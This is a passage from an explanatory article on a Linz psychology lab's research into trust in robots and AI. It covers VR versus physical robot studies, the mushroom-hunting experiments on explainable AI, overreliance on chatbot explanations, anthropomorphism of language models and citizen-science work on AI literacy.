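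Leichtmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. They had preregistered it, recording their plan in advance so that they could not quietly change it to suit the results. But the introductions made less difference than they had expected, and they could not recruit more people in the time available. They propose joint studies by several labs. They also draw on the 2022 paper to argue that HRI researchers should observe and explore more before testing firm hypotheses. That is a reasonable defence of a game in a museum, but an exploratory study is a weak basis for telling engineers what to build.

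VR could make larger samples affordable if people respond to a virtual robot as they would to a real one. Roland Haring, the technical director of the Futurelab, told Ars Electronica that they might not, because people feel safe in a virtual world.

In *Can VR Robots Stand in for the Real Thing?* (2026), which Johannes Kepler University Linz summarises on its research portal, Mara, Winklbauer, Siedl and Leichtmann compared 61 people who had worked with the physical cobot with 39 who had worked with its virtual twin. They preregistered the comparison and used the same procedure, game and robot behaviour in both settings. None of the participants' ratings, including trust and attitudes towards the robot, differed significantly between the groups. Tasks took longer with the physical robot, the effects of the introductions carried over only partly, and the VR study cost substantially less.

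The matching ratings are encouraging but do not prove that the two settings are equivalent. By a standard calculation, comparing groups of 61 and 39 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Smaller differences would often go undetected. The researchers were also comparing two separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to the robots. According to the guidelines, participants averaged 29 years old in VR and 35 in mixed reality.

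The partial replication is the more troubling result for a lab that wants to test cause and effect, because average ratings can match across settings even if a change to the robot or its introduction works in only one of them. In the guidelines' example, trust rose over the VR session among people who had seen the longer introduction and tended to fall among the others, but the researchers could not find this pattern with the physical robot.

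Both groups also played a game set in an imaginary underwater world, so comparing them can show the effect of a real robot but not of a real workplace. Haring had pointed out that people have different expectations about safety in Deep Space 8K than in a factory.

Researchers outside Linz have found closer agreement between VR and the real world for a different task. *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction in Socially Aware Robot* (2026) reports that people judged the way a robot moved around them similarly in both settings, and also behaved consistently across them. How well VR works may depend on what people have to do with the robot.

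Mara and her co-authors recommend VR as a complement to studies with physical robots. A lab could use VR to compare many signals cheaply, then test the best ones on a physical robot. The arm movement that did well in the guessing game would be a good first choice.

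## From acceptance of machines to justified trust in AI

In the earlier Volkswagen Foundation interview, Mara wanted to shape machines "so that we accept them", but by 2022 she often found acceptance too simple a goal. She told Ars Electronica that people tend to like robots with rounded shapes and friendly eyes, but that such robots can also manipulate them more easily. Studies had shown that people give away personal data more quickly when a cute robot asks for it, even data that could reveal a password.

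Mara's emphasis has changed more than her view. In the earlier interview, she already wanted people to understand what a robot would do next. In *The demystification of the robot*, a talk from the same period, Mara (2018) called for machines that can explain themselves. Although she no longer treats higher acceptance as a success in itself, she still studies acceptance. Besides the study of banking chatbots, Johannes Kepler University Linz lists a 2026 paper of hers on the acceptance of AI in human resources.

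The newer emphasis on justified trust fits human-centred AI better, because that approach judges a system partly by how much control people keep. Someone who accepts whatever a machine recommends has given up most of that control. To keep it, people need to be able to recognise bad advice and refuse it.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), more trust is not desirable in itself, and trust has to match reliability under the conditions that users experience. For example, an app that identifies mushrooms may do well on its developers' sharp photographs but badly on a hiker's blurred picture from a dark wood, and the hiker's trust should depend on how well the app handles pictures taken there.

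Accepting more of an AI system's verdicts does not always lead to better decisions. In an invented example, a system classes ten mushrooms as edible or poisonous and is right on seven. One user follows all ten verdicts and is right seven times. Another follows six of the seven correct verdicts and one of the three wrong ones. This user is right eight times, because with only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right one. A third user has heard that the system is right 70 per cent of the time, and follows seven verdicts chosen at random.

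| User (invented example) | Correct verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 7 |
| Chooses well | 6 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 8 |
| Chooses at random (average) | 4.9 of 7 | 2.1 of 3 | 5.8 |

The second user accepts less of the advice than the first and does better. The third accepts as much as the second, a rate that exactly matches the system's reliability, but does worst of all. So people need some way of telling which verdicts to doubt, because being sceptical 30 per cent of the time isn't enough.

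The count of right decisions also doesn't measure how bad each mistake is. Leaving an edible mushroom in the ground does little harm, while eating a poisonous one can be fatal. The second user made eight right decisions but might still have been poisoned if the one wrong verdict they followed was "edible".

To tell which users trusted the system appropriately, a psychologist would have to look beyond the users and find out how reliable the system is and, for individual decisions, which verdicts were correct. For verdicts about mushrooms, an expert can supply that knowledge. But when someone asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, there may be no agreed right answer, so it is much harder to say what calibrated trust would be.

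Researchers also have to separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do, because the two can diverge. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which changing the task altered how much people relied on AI without a corresponding change in the trust they reported.

### The mushroom experiments

Mara told Ars Electronica that trust in a recommendation only matters when something is at stake. Mushroom hunting suited her research because many people can imagine the risk of eating the wrong mushroom, even if they expect nothing worse than nausea. Her lab and the university's Visual Data Science Lab used mushroom hunting to test explainable AI, meaning methods that show people what a system's output is based on. For this, the researchers had trained an image classifier on thousands of photos of forest mushrooms.

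In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, using an app that showed them an AI's classification of each picture. The researchers formed four groups by independently varying whether participants saw explanations of the classifications and whether they received information about how the AI worked.

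There were two kinds of explanations. An attribution-based explanation marks the parts of a photo that contributed most to the classification. An example-based explanation shows similar pictures from the system's training data, so that the user can compare them with the mushroom.

People who saw explanations made better decisions and had better-calibrated trust than those who did not. The lesson about AI had no detectable effect on performance, which the researchers had not expected. Participants' prior knowledge of AI or mushrooms did not matter either. If the groups were about equal in size, a moderate benefit from the lesson would probably have shown up in a sample of 410, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. A likely reason the lesson had no detectable effect is that knowing how a classifier works in general does not tell people whether it has misidentified a particular mushroom.

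The team tested explanations again at a media art festival in Linz. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports that 328 visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest and played the game on a tablet. Explanations again helped people judge which mushrooms were edible and decide which to pick, but this time they had no significant effect on trust or acceptance.

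*Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (Hinterreiter, Humer et al., 2023), an overview of the project, concludes that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and thereby to better decisions. The festival results are clearer evidence that explanations improve decisions than that they do so through more adequate trust. They don't rule out the role of trust, since people can trust the AI's correct verdicts more and its wrong ones less while their average trust stays the same, but a general trust rating cannot show whether that happened.

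*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter et al., 2024) compared types of explanation with 501 participants. One group saw heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. Another saw the most similar example pictures, and a third saw concepts that parts of the network had learned to detect. The example pictures improved decisions most overall, while the heat maps may help ordinary users less than their popularity suggests.

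The effects also varied from mushroom to mushroom, so the same explanation method can help people with one picture and mislead them with the next. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. The random chooser in the invented example cannot tell wrong classifications from correct ones.

### When explanations persuade

These earlier experiments used image classifiers, and their results may not apply to chatbots. A user can compare two photos of mushrooms by eye, whereas a chatbot explains its answer in fluent sentences that can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong.

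Newer research suggests that this is a real problem. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Overreliance fell when answers included links to sources or when the explanations of wrong answers contained visible contradictions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions in which written reasoning from the AI led more people to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. Experienced tutors were generally less prone to this mistake than online participants, but the two groups did not differ significantly when written reasoning was the only explanation.

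Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people follow correct advice or override wrong advice. If an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise this share, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

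*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls it a false assumption that explanations can calibrate trust. It cites a study in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. The mushroom experiments count against such a general claim, because explanations did improve people's decisions there. Both sets of results fit the narrower conclusion that explanations help when they show where and why the AI might fail, which *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) attributes to earlier work by Vasconcelos and others.

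Mara also made a simpler proposal in her 2024 talk to industry, that a system should tell people how reliable its result is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some support for this. In visual reasoning tasks, accuracy was highest when people saw the AI's predicted probabilities, although the differences from other kinds of added information were not significant. Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's prediction at all. A stated probability also helps only if it is accurate.

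Another option is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them why the AI's recommendation might be wrong. *Is That Clear?* notes that such measures can reduce overreliance even though users rate them less favourably. A designer who wanted acceptance above all would probably remove them.

### Knowledge and anthropomorphism

People may also trust a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its answers, such as the impression that somebody is there. In *Beyond Disposition*, a paper for the April 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Mara, Bauer, Tschopp, Grosswieser and Kraus examined who is most likely to anthropomorphise a language model. *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), an announcement from Human-IST, the Fribourg institute where Marisa Tschopp works, summarises the study.

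The researchers used vignettes, short scenarios based on realistic excerpts from conversations with a language model. They compared laypeople with AI experts and tested how well personality traits and knowledge of AI predicted anthropomorphism. They also looked at how anthropomorphism related to people's intention to use the system and to moral care, roughly their moral concern for it.

Knowledge of AI was the better predictor of anthropomorphism. In both groups, people who knew more anthropomorphised the model less. Laypeople who anthropomorphised it more also had stronger intentions to use it. Among experts, anthropomorphism was associated with discomfort.

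The result for laypeople shows why acceptance is a poor guide. Those who saw the model as human-like were keener to use it, although seeming human does not make a model more accurate. If teaching people about AI reduced anthropomorphism, it might also make some of them less interested in using chatbots. A company measuring acceptance would count that as a failure, although they might simply have formed a more realistic view.

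The correlation doesn't show whether teaching would have this effect. Learning about language models may make them seem less human, but people who never saw them as human may also be more inclined to study how they work. Something else, such as long experience with software, may explain both. Human-IST calls knowledge a "central lever", which implies that increasing it would change how people see AI. To show that, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group and compare it with another.

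Two experiments have tested parts of this idea. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited them with more mental capacities. The way AI is described can therefore increase anthropomorphism. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by playing the part of one scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but they did not rate themselves as significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them.

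Knowledge may not remove anthropomorphism altogether. Ibrahim and Cheng, in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe it as an automatic and unconscious response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. This is compatible with the findings of Mara and her co-authors, since experts can anthropomorphise less than laypeople and still do it. The experts' discomfort might come from noticing a reaction they think is mistaken, although the study did not establish this.

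### How people picture AI

In 2022, Mara told Ars Electronica she feared that the usual images of humanlike robots led people to overestimate what was technically feasible, or to worry that machines could replace them. She pointed out that most intelligent machines are either algorithms without a body or specialised robots that look mechanical. She returned to how people picture AI in "Faces of AI", a four-page article written with her colleagues Meloni and Meyer for the magazine *Interactions*. Johannes Kepler University Linz dates the article to February 2026.

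Both effects that Mara feared would be failures of calibration. Someone who thinks AI can do anything may follow its bad advice, and someone who fears it may reject its good advice. But the lab's analysis of media images shows only which pictures are common. To find out how these pictures affect viewers, researchers could randomly show some people an android and others a person using software, then test how well each group detects an AI system's mistakes. Chen and colleagues' experiment with videos is similar, although it measured beliefs about the model's mind.

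A realistic picture of AI also goes out of date quickly. Someone who learned in 2022 what chatbots could not do, and has not checked since, would now badly underestimate them.

### Who should do the explaining

Mara's lab now wants to learn from members of the public without technical training how they imagine AI systems work and what they would need explained. The FWF, Austria's public science fund, is supporting the project, "ExplAIn Together", with 96,726 euros from March 2026 to February 2028. It focuses on two age groups, 18 to 25 and 60 or over, which the researchers call "AI natives" and "AI immigrants".

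About ten people from each group will work as citizen scientists. They will help adapt the research process to their own age group and collect the data, and those who are interested can help interpret the results. This gives the public considerably more influence than in the mushroom forest, where visitors took part in an experiment that others had designed. Twenty people cannot represent two generations, but they may well notice a confusing question or a missing topic that the researchers would overlook.

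Some evidence suggests that age matters. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 1,530 American adults from four generations with a simulated language model. They varied whether it used speech as well as text, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". The generations responded differently, and the youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, stood out. The two age groups in the Linz project leave out everyone between 26 and 59, but another of the lab's projects, UPLIFT_AI, deals with how employees in Upper Austria perceive AI and how to improve their knowledge of it.

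A critic could object that educating users makes the public responsible for a problem that companies created. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, writes that developers design most AI models to produce informal, first-person text and engineer synthetic voices to sound human. People who then mistake a chatbot for a kind of person are responding to the design much as its makers intended. A course in AI literacy would leave that design unchanged, and a company could use the course to shift blame to users when something went wrong.

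This is a good objection to replacing better design with education, but Mara proposes both. In her 2018 talk, she wanted experts to explain basic concepts to the public and engineers to build explainable machines. In her 2024 talk, she still wanted people to learn in advance why an organisation is introducing a system, how it works and where its limits are, and the system to make itself understandable while they use it.

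Results from Mara's own lab suggest that what makers do matters more than what users learn about AI. In the online mushroom experiment, explanations built into the app improved decisions, but the lesson about AI did not. The experiment tested only one short lesson about one kind of system, so other teaching might still help. But the result suggests that a company should not expect users to catch an app's mistakes just because they have read how it works.

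Asking makers to build AI systems that explain themselves is not enough either, because a company that profits from acceptance has little reason to prefer explanations that expose errors over ones that sound convincing. The newer findings on written reasoning show how easily people could mistake a persuasive explanation for a helpful one. It would be better to require makers to show that people reject a system's wrong answers more often with its explanations than without them.

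Makers also have to provide the reliability figures that calibrated trust depends on, or let independent testers measure them. A hiker who uses an app to identify one mushroom cannot work out from that result how often the app is wrong, however much the hiker knows about AI. Education can at least teach people to ask for the error rate before they rely on the app.
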